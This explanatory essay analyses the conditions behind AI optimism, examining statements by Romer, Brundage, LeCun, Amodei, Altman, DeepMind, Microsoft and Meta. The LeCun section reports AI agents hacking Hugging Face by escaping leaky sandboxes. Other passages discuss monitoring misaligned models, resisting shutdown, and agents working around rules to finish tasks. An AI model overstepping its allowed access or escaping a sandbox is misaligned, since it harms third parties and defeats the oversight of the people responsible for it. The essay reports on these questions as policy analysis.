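# What AI Optimists Think Must Go Right, and Where Safety Researchers Disagree

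## What conditional optimism is and how to find its conditions

Conditional optimism is the view that an outcome will be good if people take certain actions, rather than no matter what they do. Many people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well are conditional optimists, including heads of AI companies, academics, government officials and researchers in alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Other safety researchers expect worse, and they usually argue from threat models, step-by-step accounts of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. Comparing the two camps is hard because optimists seldom write out everything that has to go right. They state some conditions, mention others in passing, and leave the rest for the reader to work out.

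### Presents and treehouses

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer described complacent optimism as "the feeling of a child waiting for presents". He compared a conditional optimist to a child who thinks a treehouse could be really cool, given some wood and nails and a few other kids to help. Romer first wrote this in 2016 and repeated it after sharing the 2018 Nobel prize in economics.

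Romer's subject was climate change. At a meeting that summer, he had discussed a paper by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff on two centuries of resource prices. Yearly extraction had grown a hundredfold or a thousandfold, yet prices showed no long-run tendency to rise. Someone asked how this optimistic finding fitted with the risk of harmful climate change. Romer answered that progress looks free because it returns so much for so little effort. But it comes from things people do, he said, and bad policy can direct their efforts the wrong way. While nobody pays for emitting greenhouse gases, an inventor who makes fossil fuel cheaper to extract does harm.

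Romer then wrote that if policies start modestly, grow over time and steer innovation toward beneficial discoveries, people can end extreme poverty, raise living standards and reduce the damage to nature. He had in mind a tax on greenhouse gases that would start very low, with a commitment to raise it steadily.

Someone could accept all of this and still expect things to go badly, because the if-then sentence leaves open whether any government will pass the tax. Romer thought it would be difficult to get the United States to take the lead. He also left out of his "if" the condition that other nations join, though in a closing note he said he was "willing to bet" that this would be easier than most people think once the United States had acted. Romer also believed that conditional optimism is better than pessimism at spurring people to act, but that is a separate claim about psychology, and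 he gave little evidence for it.

### The first conditional case for AI

In October 2017 the European Parliament held a workshop on whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. Four of the speakers turned their answers into papers (Boucher, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, 2018). *Scaling Up Humanity: The Case for Conditional Optimism about Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, then a technology policy researcher at Oxford, appeared in the Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018).

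Brundage considered AI unusual because it combines skills that people think of as human with the advantages of software, which anyone can copy and speed up, and because its owners can use it for almost any goal. He expected three large benefits: faster work on hard tasks, including science; better coordination, for instance through automated monitoring of arms control agreements; and a society in which people live well without having to work.

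Brundage sets out his conditions in a short passage before discussing the benefits. The passage also appears in the Spanish edition by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?*. Perhaps the most important condition, Brundage wrote, is solving the control problem. People must learn to make AI systems pursue the goals they are given without doing damage as they learn, misreading what people want or resisting human control. The other two conditions are political. Power and wealth must not become unduly concentrated, and developers must not neglect safety in a reckless race to get ahead. To focus the discussion, Brundage then assumes that all of this has been solved and spends most of the paper on the benefits. He acknowledges that the paper is not a prediction and that it examines only one side of the issue.

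All three conditions are outcomes, and Brundage does not say who has to do what to achieve them, or by when. "Solve the control problem" also combines how hard the problem is with how much time developers allow for it before they build something stronger, and developers control only the time. AI may one day help states check on each other, but developers will need some way of trusting each other before then if they want to avoid a reckless race. Brundage ends by saying that he knows of no reason why the political difficulties should be insuperable. This is an argument that success is possible, but it does not show how likely success is.

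Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, made a nearly unconditional case for optimism in the same collection. He argued that AI becomes more intelligent only slowly, and only when people set it new and harder problems and reward success, so no system will improve itself out of human control. But if AI becomes as capable as people push it to become, much depends on how hard AI companies decide to push.

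### How to read an optimistic text

A condition is anything that must be true for the optimistic conclusion to follow. It is a decision if some named actor can choose whether to meet it, and a background assumption if nobody can. A condition that the author doesn't state is also an implicit premise. A reader can use these terms to analyze any optimistic text in the same five steps.

1. State the conclusion as a claim that could turn out false. "AI will be good for us" is too loose to work with. "AI-written propaganda will not decide elections" will do.
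2. List the premises the author states, including those in asides and closing notes, like Romer's bet on other nations.
3. Supply the implicit premises. Imagine that every stated premise is true and the conclusion fails anyway, and describe how that happens. The missing premise is whatever rules the story out. Choose the weakest one that does so, since a stronger one puts words in the author's mouth.
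4. Separate decisions from background assumptions.
5. Write each decision as an actor, an act, a deadline and a sign that outsiders could observe.

The third step is usually necessary. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from podcast interviews and found at least one implicit premise behind 76% of the conclusions.

The fourth step takes the most judgement, and several terms that recur in the AI debate show why. Some of them name things that developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time, could decide to do:

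- Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.
- A waiting period is a required delay before a new model may be used to help build more capable ones.
- An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with roughly the access of an employee inside an AI company. The company decides whether to let one in, unless a government decides for it.

The difficulty of alignment is a background assumption. Other conditions are part assumption and part decision, and it is best to separate the two parts. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. Companies choose whether to attempt it, but nobody chooses how fast it would go once it worked. Another is a warning shot, a limited AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger in time to act. Nobody can count on getting one, but governments decide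 how to respond if it happens.

Deadlines in AI are usually events, such as a company first using a model to help build its successor, because nobody knows when these will happen. The observable sign matters because without one, outsiders can't check a company's claim that it has kept a promise. Romer's tax fits this form easily. The United States government (actor) passes a greenhouse gas tax with a fixed schedule of increases (act), starting right away (deadline), and anyone can look up the law (sign). The background assumption is that small incentives produce a lot of innovation, and Romer cites the history of resource prices as evidence.

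An implicit premise is part of the argument, even though its author may never have thought of it. An author's conduct is a different kind of evidence. If a company head calls for pacing and then speeds up a release, that shows how the company behaves under pressure, but the call may still have been sincere. Neither the text nor the conduct reveals private belief. Koçak and colleagues caution that, in their own results, the reasoning people express need not be the reasoning that led them to their opinion. Similarly, Pablo notes in an Effective Altruism Forum entry that the objection a critic raises is often not the "true rejection", because the critic would still reject the view if that objection were fully answered.

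### An example: LeCun on persuasion

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and was for years chief AI scientist at Meta. He is among the least worried of the field's leading figures. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Fridman asked him whether an AI system that could convince anyone of anything would be a weapon on the scale of nuclear weapons.

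LeCun said no, arguing that a hostile government's system would be talking not to the voter but to the voter's AI assistant, "which is going to be as smart as theirs". The assistant would discard the message as a spam filter discards junk mail. He also argued that an attacker would not get far ahead, because any breakthrough would be "widely disseminated really quickly". Others reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, within three months. Engineers take what they know to new employers, and knowing that something is possible gives rivals a reason to try it.

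LeCun gives four premises for concluding that AI persuasion is a manageable risk: people will have assistants at least as smart as the attacker, those assistants will block the attacks, countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, and breakthroughs spread. The first and last are forecasts about what people will own and what companies will share, and they will come true only if somebody acts.

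| Actor | Act | Deadline | Observable sign | What LeCun said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, and governments where the market does not reach | Give everyone an assistant about as capable as the strongest persuasive systems, in their own language | Before mass persuasion by AI becomes cheap | The gap between free assistants and the best models at spotting manipulation | Predicts the assistants, without saying who provides them |
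| Developers of frontier models | Do not keep the strongest models private for long | Each time they finish one | Months until the public has a model as good | Opposes keeping AI "under lock and key" |
| Makers of assistants | Build assistants that work for the user, and sell no one a way past them | Before people depend on assistants for their news | Outside audits of what assistants block and promote | Warns of a few companies controlling what people see, and wants open-source platforms |
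| Users | Let the assistant screen their messages, and leave it on | Once they have one | The share of messages that pass through an assistant | Expects assistants to mediate every digital interaction |

LeCun's argument depends heavily on one remaining background assumption, that defenders have the advantage when both sides have equally capable AI. His premises establish parity at most, because breakthroughs that spread quickly reach attackers as well as defenders. Parity might favour the defence, since an assistant can check facts and knows its owner's habits, but perhaps not if a persuader can try a thousand approaches and needs only one to work. No company or government can decide which side parity favours, although experiments could measure it.

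The second row of the table also describes a decision that others oppose. As LeCun acknowledged in the interview, people who fear that terrorists could use a strong model want companies to restrict access to it. He thought it more dangerous for a handful of proprietary systems to control everyone's information.

His conduct since then fits what he said. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports a June 2026 speech at the United Nations in which LeCun, who had left Meta, called open-source platforms "the only way" to AI that serves many cultures. He has also helped to launch Project Tapestry, in which partners train a shared model by exchanging its numerical parameters while keeping their data at home, so he evidently regards openness as something people have to build. In the same speech he said that most countries cannot necessarily afford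 to build their own large language models. That weakens the premise about breakthroughs, because an idea may spread across the industry in three months without the money and computing power needed to use it at full scale.

LeCun's remarks about rogue AI agents also contain conditions. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about a run of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said he had "zero concerns" and called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents should have been in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running software, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Preventing such incidents requires AI companies to build secure sandboxes and supervise what runs inside. LeCun added that many of these companies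 do not understand cybersecurity, so by his own account they were failing to meet this condition. His calm therefore also depends on any failures being small enough to repair until the companies improve. He made a similar point in 2024, when he called it "ridiculous" to think that getting AI's guardrails slightly wrong would kill everyone.

### Which conditions are cruxes

A careful reading can produce dozens of conditions, but most of them don't explain why two people disagree. A crux is a question on which changing your mind would substantially change your overall conclusion. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, built a conversation method on this idea, and its instructor Duncan Sabien described the method in *Double Crux* in 2017. An entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong gives a simple example. Two people disagree about whether a lake is safe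 to swim in because one believes there are crocodiles in it and the other does not. The crocodile question is a double crux because either person would change their mind about swimming if persuaded about the crocodiles.

Probability makes this exact. Let C be a condition, such as "ordinary people have assistants as capable as the strongest persuasive systems". Then

P(good) = P(good | C) × P(C) + P(good | not C) × P(not C)

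Here P(C) is the chance that the condition holds, and P(good | C) is the chance of a good outcome given that it does. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both put P(good | C) at 0.95 and P(good | not C) at 0.35, but the optimist gives C a chance of 0.8 and the pessimist 0.3. (All the numbers here are invented.)

- Optimist: 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.83
- Pessimist: 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.53

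They agree on how likely a good outcome is with and without C, so their disagreement about how likely C is explains the whole gap of 0.30. When two people share these conditional probabilities, the gap equals the difference C makes multiplied by their disagreement about C, here 0.60 × 0.50. If C raised the chance of a good outcome by only 0.05, the same disagreement would produce a gap of 0.025, and settling it would hardly be worth the effort. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) applies much the same test when it asks language models to find the cruxes of a forecasting question. The models must look for sub-questions on which reasonable forecasters would disagree and where that disagreement would most shift the estimate, and must word each one as a neutral question of fact.

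People can also agree on how likely C is but disagree about what happens without it. Suppose both put P(C) at 0.5 and P(good | C) at 0.95, but the optimist puts the chance of a good outcome without C at 0.8 and the pessimist puts it at 0.1. Their overall probabilities of a good outcome are then 0.875 and 0.525. If they learn that C has come about, both move to 0.95, but if they learn that it has failed, they move further apart, to 0.8 and 0.1. More evidence about whether C will happen cannot settle their disagreement about how likely a good outcome is without it.

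When C is a decision, P(good | C) is the chance of a good outcome in worlds where somebody makes that decision, and those worlds may be better in other ways. For example, a company that delays a model voluntarily may also have careful managers and a competent regulator. Forcing a careless company to delay could therefore help much less than the conditional probability suggests.

Multiplying the chances of several conditions can also mislead, because the conditions are seldom independent. Five independent conditions, each with a chance of 0.8, have a joint chance of only 0.33. If meeting the first raised the chance of each of the others to 0.95, the joint chance would be 0.65. Eric Drexler makes this point in *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*. He argues that someone working on one problem should assume the others will be solved, because the whole effort can succeed only in those worlds, and that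 solving one problem often helps with the next. His main example is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If people can steer it, they can use it to write software with proofs of security, which in turn protects them against hostile AI.

Drexler would drop the odds altogether: "Participants weigh options, not odds." Spectators estimate where events are heading, while participants start from success and work backward to what it requires. This method suits an engineer choosing what to build on top of steerable AI. It is less help to a company deciding whether to delay a model because steering might fail, since that decision depends on how likely steering is to work, and the method assumes it does.

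## What AI company leaders say must go right

The leaders of the big AI companies make many of the decisions their optimism depends on, but they also want a lot from others, mainly lawmakers and rival companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the longest list of conditions, and it has grown considerably since 2024.

### How Anthropic's conditions grew

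In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and peace. He thought market forces would bring the technology and many of its benefits largely regardless of what anyone did, but that people's actions could greatly change the risks. Peace and democracy were exceptions because he saw no strong reason why AI would favour them by itself, so he thought democracies would have to take the lead and keep it. He was still optimistic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

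*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) dealt with the risks. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood excerpts, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. He thought the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully, but he called stopping the technology, or even slowing it much, untenable. His conditions were therefore mostly about how to build it. He said developers should give their models a good character, learn to understand their inner workings, monitor them and publish what they find, and lawmakers should start by requiring transparency.

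Amodei also rejected the argument that powerful AI will almost inevitably seek power. He said it contained a hidden assumption that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter replied that people had argued carefully for this conclusion, rather than assuming it. If the commenter is right, alignment is harder than Amodei thinks, and good choices by developers will achieve less.

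By June 2026, Amodei wanted binding law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had until then backed only transparency rules, because a law written before the dangers were clear would probably address the wrong ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that mattered little could take up nearly all the compliance work while some of the biggest risks were left out. Amodei decided that the risks had arrived after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity.

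He based his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. An outside body would test every AI model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He thought governments might have to go further if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

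Safe models are not enough for the outcome Amodei hopes for. People must also share in the wealth and keep their freedom, so the June essay contains many decisions for others:

- Governments track AI's effect on jobs, reward employers who keep their staff, and make up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If demand for labour falls for good, they may have to pay many people a long-term income, perhaps from taxes on AI companies or capital gains.
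- Drug regulators prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. Approval now takes seven to eight years, and a flood of new drugs could jam the system.
- Lawmakers ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk. They also give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's.
- Democracies share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, and build a coalition that other countries will want to join.
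- AI companies accept checks on their own power. Anthropic's example is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose job is to hold the company to its mission.

Three months later Amodei gave up his objection to slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply that summer, and he took the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a warning to every company. He also now saw a good use for the extra time. Researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of 2023, he wrote, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn plenty from current models. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if it is spent on alignment, which companies would have to choose to do.

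He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company lets in embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments have to support it.
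3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and face up to the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic has committed to it. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator invited into a company can report a broken promise but cannot punish it. Amodei's plan needs an authority that can, and the first step does not create one, though he did ask governments to make that step compulsory.

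### The argument from right choices

In November, Amodei (2026) set out the general argument behind these proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that people can never bring the risks of AI to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small." He rejected the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

Whether a terrorist can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can inspect its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI should also be one of the best defences against badly built AI. A careful company can't remove the danger by staying out, because many other organisations can build powerful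 AI, but it may be able to change how they behave by taking part.

Amodei calls the way this would happen a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. It also competes for staff, and when recruits choose it because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

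Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practice, and he considers even Anthropic's practice woefully inadequate. Amodei's recruiting example also shows only that rivals will copy a practice that helps them hire good engineers and requires little sacrifice. It gives no reason to think they would also copy a long delay to a valuable model, which is a much larger sacrifice. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure also pushes companies away from better practice, which is partly why he wants laws.

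Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. The difficulty is with later systems. Every developer could train its models carefully, inspect them, and hold back any that look wrong, and people could still lose control of a model because nobody recognized its flaw. To rule this out, Amodei must assume that developers will be able to detect and correct serious misalignment before a model is too capable to stop. Detecting it may be too hard, however much money and time they spend.

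Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development because authoritarian states must not build it first, because of its benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. On the last point, he adds in parentheses, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He gives no deadline and doesn't say what evidence would change Anthropic's mind or who would judge it. If Anthropic stopped alone, everyone else would still be building. Anthropic has separately raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause development. According to Scientific American, it set two conditions: the leading labs would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told the magazine that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

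### Five principles for a law

Amodei wants legislation because a single company that breaks ranks could put the public at risk, even if Anthropic and most of the others behaved perfectly. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what he would put in it:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
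2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

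In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block deployment. By November, he wanted it to be able to block training and internal use as well. This is a large change, since a company could use a model to build a stronger one without selling it to the public.

The fourth principle requires someone to draw a line somewhere between routine uses of AI and full recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei as explaining that companies have for years used AI for routine jobs, such as making calculations on their chips more efficient. Amodei doesn't object to this. In full recursive self-improvement, as he uses the term, each model builds the next without any human intervening or understanding what happens. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend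 substantially. It would apply only to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities".

The effect of the wait depends on which improvements count as significant. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger it, which may be why Lifland calls it generous to assume, as he does in his modelling, that the rule would cover every incremental improvement. Outsiders also can't easily see what a company does with an unreleased model, so the fourth principle relies on the third. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment.

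For the fifth principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Thresholds tie the limit to evidence of danger, but somebody has to judge that evidence, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements. Regulators could measure computing power more easily, but it is a weaker guide to what a particular model can do.

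Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and he would not let a company escape liability for harm simply by complying. He answers the objection about China by proposing that the United States block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. These measures are supposed to preserve the American lead long enough for the United States to slow down without falling behind China. Lifland reads him as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small without an international agreement. Amodei does not say so outright, but if that is his view, his plan depends on the lead lasting longer than the safety work takes.

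### OpenAI and the moving limit

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set far fewer conditions in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He suggested first solving the alignment problem, so that people can robustly guarantee that AI systems will learn and do what humanity collectively wants in the long run. He then suggested making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and keeping any person, company or country from holding too much of it.

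His best argument for calm was that people get used to astonishing things. They marvel that a machine can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a novel. He wrote that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will be getting richer so fast that people can consider policies nobody could afford before. He also thought society could find and correct its mistakes if many people had access to the technology.

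Altman's plan works only if the mistakes are small enough to recover from. It also matters that alignment is solved first, so somebody has to withhold superintelligence until then. Altman did not say who would judge that alignment was solved, or what OpenAI would do if its models reached superintelligence before that. He was already writing that "the takeoff has started". People would also need some way to settle what they "collectively want", and Altman urged the world to start discussing this soon.

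In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described two schools of thought. One expects AI to behave like earlier technologies, with time for people to adapt and ordinary policy tools that work. OpenAI thought this view fitted AI at about its level at the time, and that most developers and uses should face little extra regulation and "certainly" no patchwork of 50 state laws. The other school is concerned with superintelligence. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that OpenAI also called for global safety standards and testing before deployment. Amodei would give states much more freedom to regulate, at least for frontier models.

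OpenAI's leaders sounded more worried by September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and gave a section to the pacing of recursive self-improvement. According to a summary on LessWrong, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, he expects self-improvement within a few years and thinks that nobody is prepared for the consequences. OpenAI still means to use self-improvement. The first goal in its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay part of the loop. Keeping people in the loop is therefore a research problem as well as a promise. If the automated researcher works faster than people can follow, OpenAI will have to slow it down or let people drop out of the loop.

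In 2025, Altman wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". On November 30, 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the belief that AI should give people as much power over their lives as possible. Altman and Brockman see this as the reason both to keep building AI and to set that limit.

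Under the proposal described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its own future, and they think every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

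There is a good economic case for this. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, whereas a common limit slows them all. Companies also benefit from safety research, because the limit rises as their safeguards improve.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word))

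Here p(word) is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N words. In practice, models predict fragments of words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and one that gave each a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, so a lower score is better.

Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before release. But it varies with the text and with how a model divides words into fragments, so companies would have to agree on both. Further training can also give a model new skills and habits that its score on predicting text does not measure. A limit "relative to people" also requires measuring people. OpenAI's first threshold instead depends on whether people can still monitor what models do.

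Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They also give no timetable. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but someone would have to organise that decision before the first lab reached the limit. OpenAI has given partial answers elsewhere. Its September proposals call for common measurements and incident reporting, led by the United States. OpenAI's *Our principles* foresees periods when the company will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure they have solved serious problems before it continues its work.

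A capability limit also does not stop people from deliberately giving up control to AI. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports Altman's view that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. Limits guard mainly against accidents. Companies and governments could still hand over their decisions to AI systems well below any threshold, so the plan also depends on them choosing not to.

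### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, gives a more technical plan for how a developer could prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. It proposes two defences against a misaligned model. The developer would train the model well, with AI helping people to judge work that they could not judge alone, and would also monitor the model and restrict what it can access in case the training fails.

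Shah and colleagues also state their assumptions, which makes their plan unusually easy to analyse:

- Developers will go on using roughly today's methods.
- AI will not stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could be by 2030.
- AI may speed up AI research, so that progress accelerates.
- Capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, relative to the computing power and research effort that go in.

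These are mostly background assumptions, but the plan depends heavily on the last one. If capabilities grow smoothly, developers can test safeguards on weaker models and fix what fails before they build stronger ones. But growth that is smooth relative to effort can still be very fast in calendar time if AI supplies the effort. A developer might then pass through several levels of capability in the time it takes to test a safeguard for one of them. The plan therefore requires someone to decide to leave enough time between models for the tests to be useful.

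Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that a somewhat slower pace would help society get AI right, but would require coordination. He has also suggested an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a separate body to watch for dangerous projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two or three years. On that timeline, governments would have to set up these bodies very quickly to have them ready before AGI arrives.

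### Microsoft's obedient models and Meta's personal ones

Microsoft's main condition concerns how its models behave. It has a "humanist superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman, as Outlook Business reported, and in September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to THE Journal, the draft requires Microsoft's models to put human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task, to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it wants a revised version to guide development from 2027.

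The case for such a code is that an agent under pressure to finish a job has a reason to get around whatever stands in its way, and much of that reason disappears if failure is acceptable. But Microsoft still has to train models that follow the code when nobody is watching, which is harder than writing it and raises the problem of alignment again. Its customers also have to accept agents that sometimes stop and report failure, when a competitor may be selling agents that finish the job.

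Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, hopes to make AI go well by spreading it widely. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), he promised everyone a superintelligence of their own that would know them well and help them achieve their goals. He contrasted this with a future in which a few organisations direct superintelligence to do all the valuable work and everyone else lives on handouts. He argued that progress has usually come from people pursuing their own aspirations. He expected the direction AI takes to be settled during the rest of the decade.

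For Meta's approach to turn out well, its assistant has to work for the user even when Meta would earn more by steering the user's attention or spending, and Meta has to deal with users whose goals are harmful. OpenAI also wants wide access, and its *Introducing AI Futures* addresses the problem of harmful users directly. It calls for a balance in which no company or oligopoly controls the economy and no malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people.

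A year after publishing the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg acknowledged new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. His caution makes sense if the strongest models are dangerous, but it weakens LeCun's premise that breakthroughs spread quickly.

### The decisions by company

In the table, "stated" marks a decision that a company or its leader has asked for or promised, and "needed" marks one that their argument requires but they have not stated. Leaders rarely give deadlines, so most of the deadlines below are the latest point at which the decision could still have its intended effect.

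| Company | Who must act | Decision | By when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier developers | Train and inspect models carefully, and hold back any that look dangerous | Before using or releasing each model | Stated |
| Anthropic | Frontier developers | Admit embedded evaluators | Now | Stated |
| Anthropic | Frontier developers | Spend the time gained by pacing on safety | During the slowdown | Stated |
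| Anthropic | US Congress | Require risk assessments and outside tests, with power to block training, internal use and release | Before AI can build its successor unaided | Stated |
| Anthropic | US Congress | Impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and moderate the industry's pace | Before AI can build its successor unaided | Stated |
| Anthropic | US and allied governments | Keep advanced chips, model weights and research secrets from China | Before the slowdown uses up the lead | Stated |
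| Anthropic | Governments | Support people who lose work, and limit AI surveillance and autonomous weapons | Before the losses or abuses become entrenched | Stated |
| Anthropic | Regulators | Punish violations that evaluators report | At the first violation | Needed |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Settle what evidence would make it stop, and who judges it | Before such evidence appears | Needed |
| OpenAI | Frontier developers | Agree on shared capability limits | Before superintelligence | Stated |
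| OpenAI | Each developer | Show that it has enough safeguards | At each threshold | Stated |
| OpenAI | Developers and governments | Spread access widely and prevent concentration | Once alignment is solved | Stated |
| OpenAI | Developers or governments | Choose the first limit, an inspector and a penalty | Before anyone reaches the limit | Needed |
| OpenAI | Companies and governments | Keep important decisions in human hands | Before they depend on AI to make them | Needed |
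| Google DeepMind | Developers | Combine careful training with monitoring and restricted access | Before models can cause severe harm | Stated |
| Google DeepMind | Governments and developers | Coordinate on a slower pace and create international bodies | Within two or three years, on Hassabis's forecast | Stated |
| Google DeepMind | Developers | Leave enough time between models to test safeguards | Before each stronger model | Needed |
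| Microsoft | Microsoft | Train models to accept shutdown and to fail rather than break rules | From 2027 | Stated |
| Microsoft | Business customers | Accept agents that sometimes stop without finishing | When they choose a supplier | Needed |
| Meta | Meta | Give everyone a personal superintelligence | By about 2030 | Stated |
| Meta | Meta | Take care over which models it makes open | Before each release | Stated |
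| Meta | Meta | Make assistants serve their users, and stop users from doing serious harm | Before people come to rely on them | Needed |

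## What academics who trust existing institutions rely on

Company leaders ask for new inspectors, new laws and limits on how capable AI may become. Some academics are optimistic because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for regulators, courts and employers to deal with it much as they dealt with earlier technologies. The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Several leading economists also think existing institutions could steer AI well, but they doubt that most workers will benefit unless governments change what businesses have an incentive to build.

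Narayanan and Kapoor think a "normal" technology can be important. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But they see AI as a tool that people can keep control of without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

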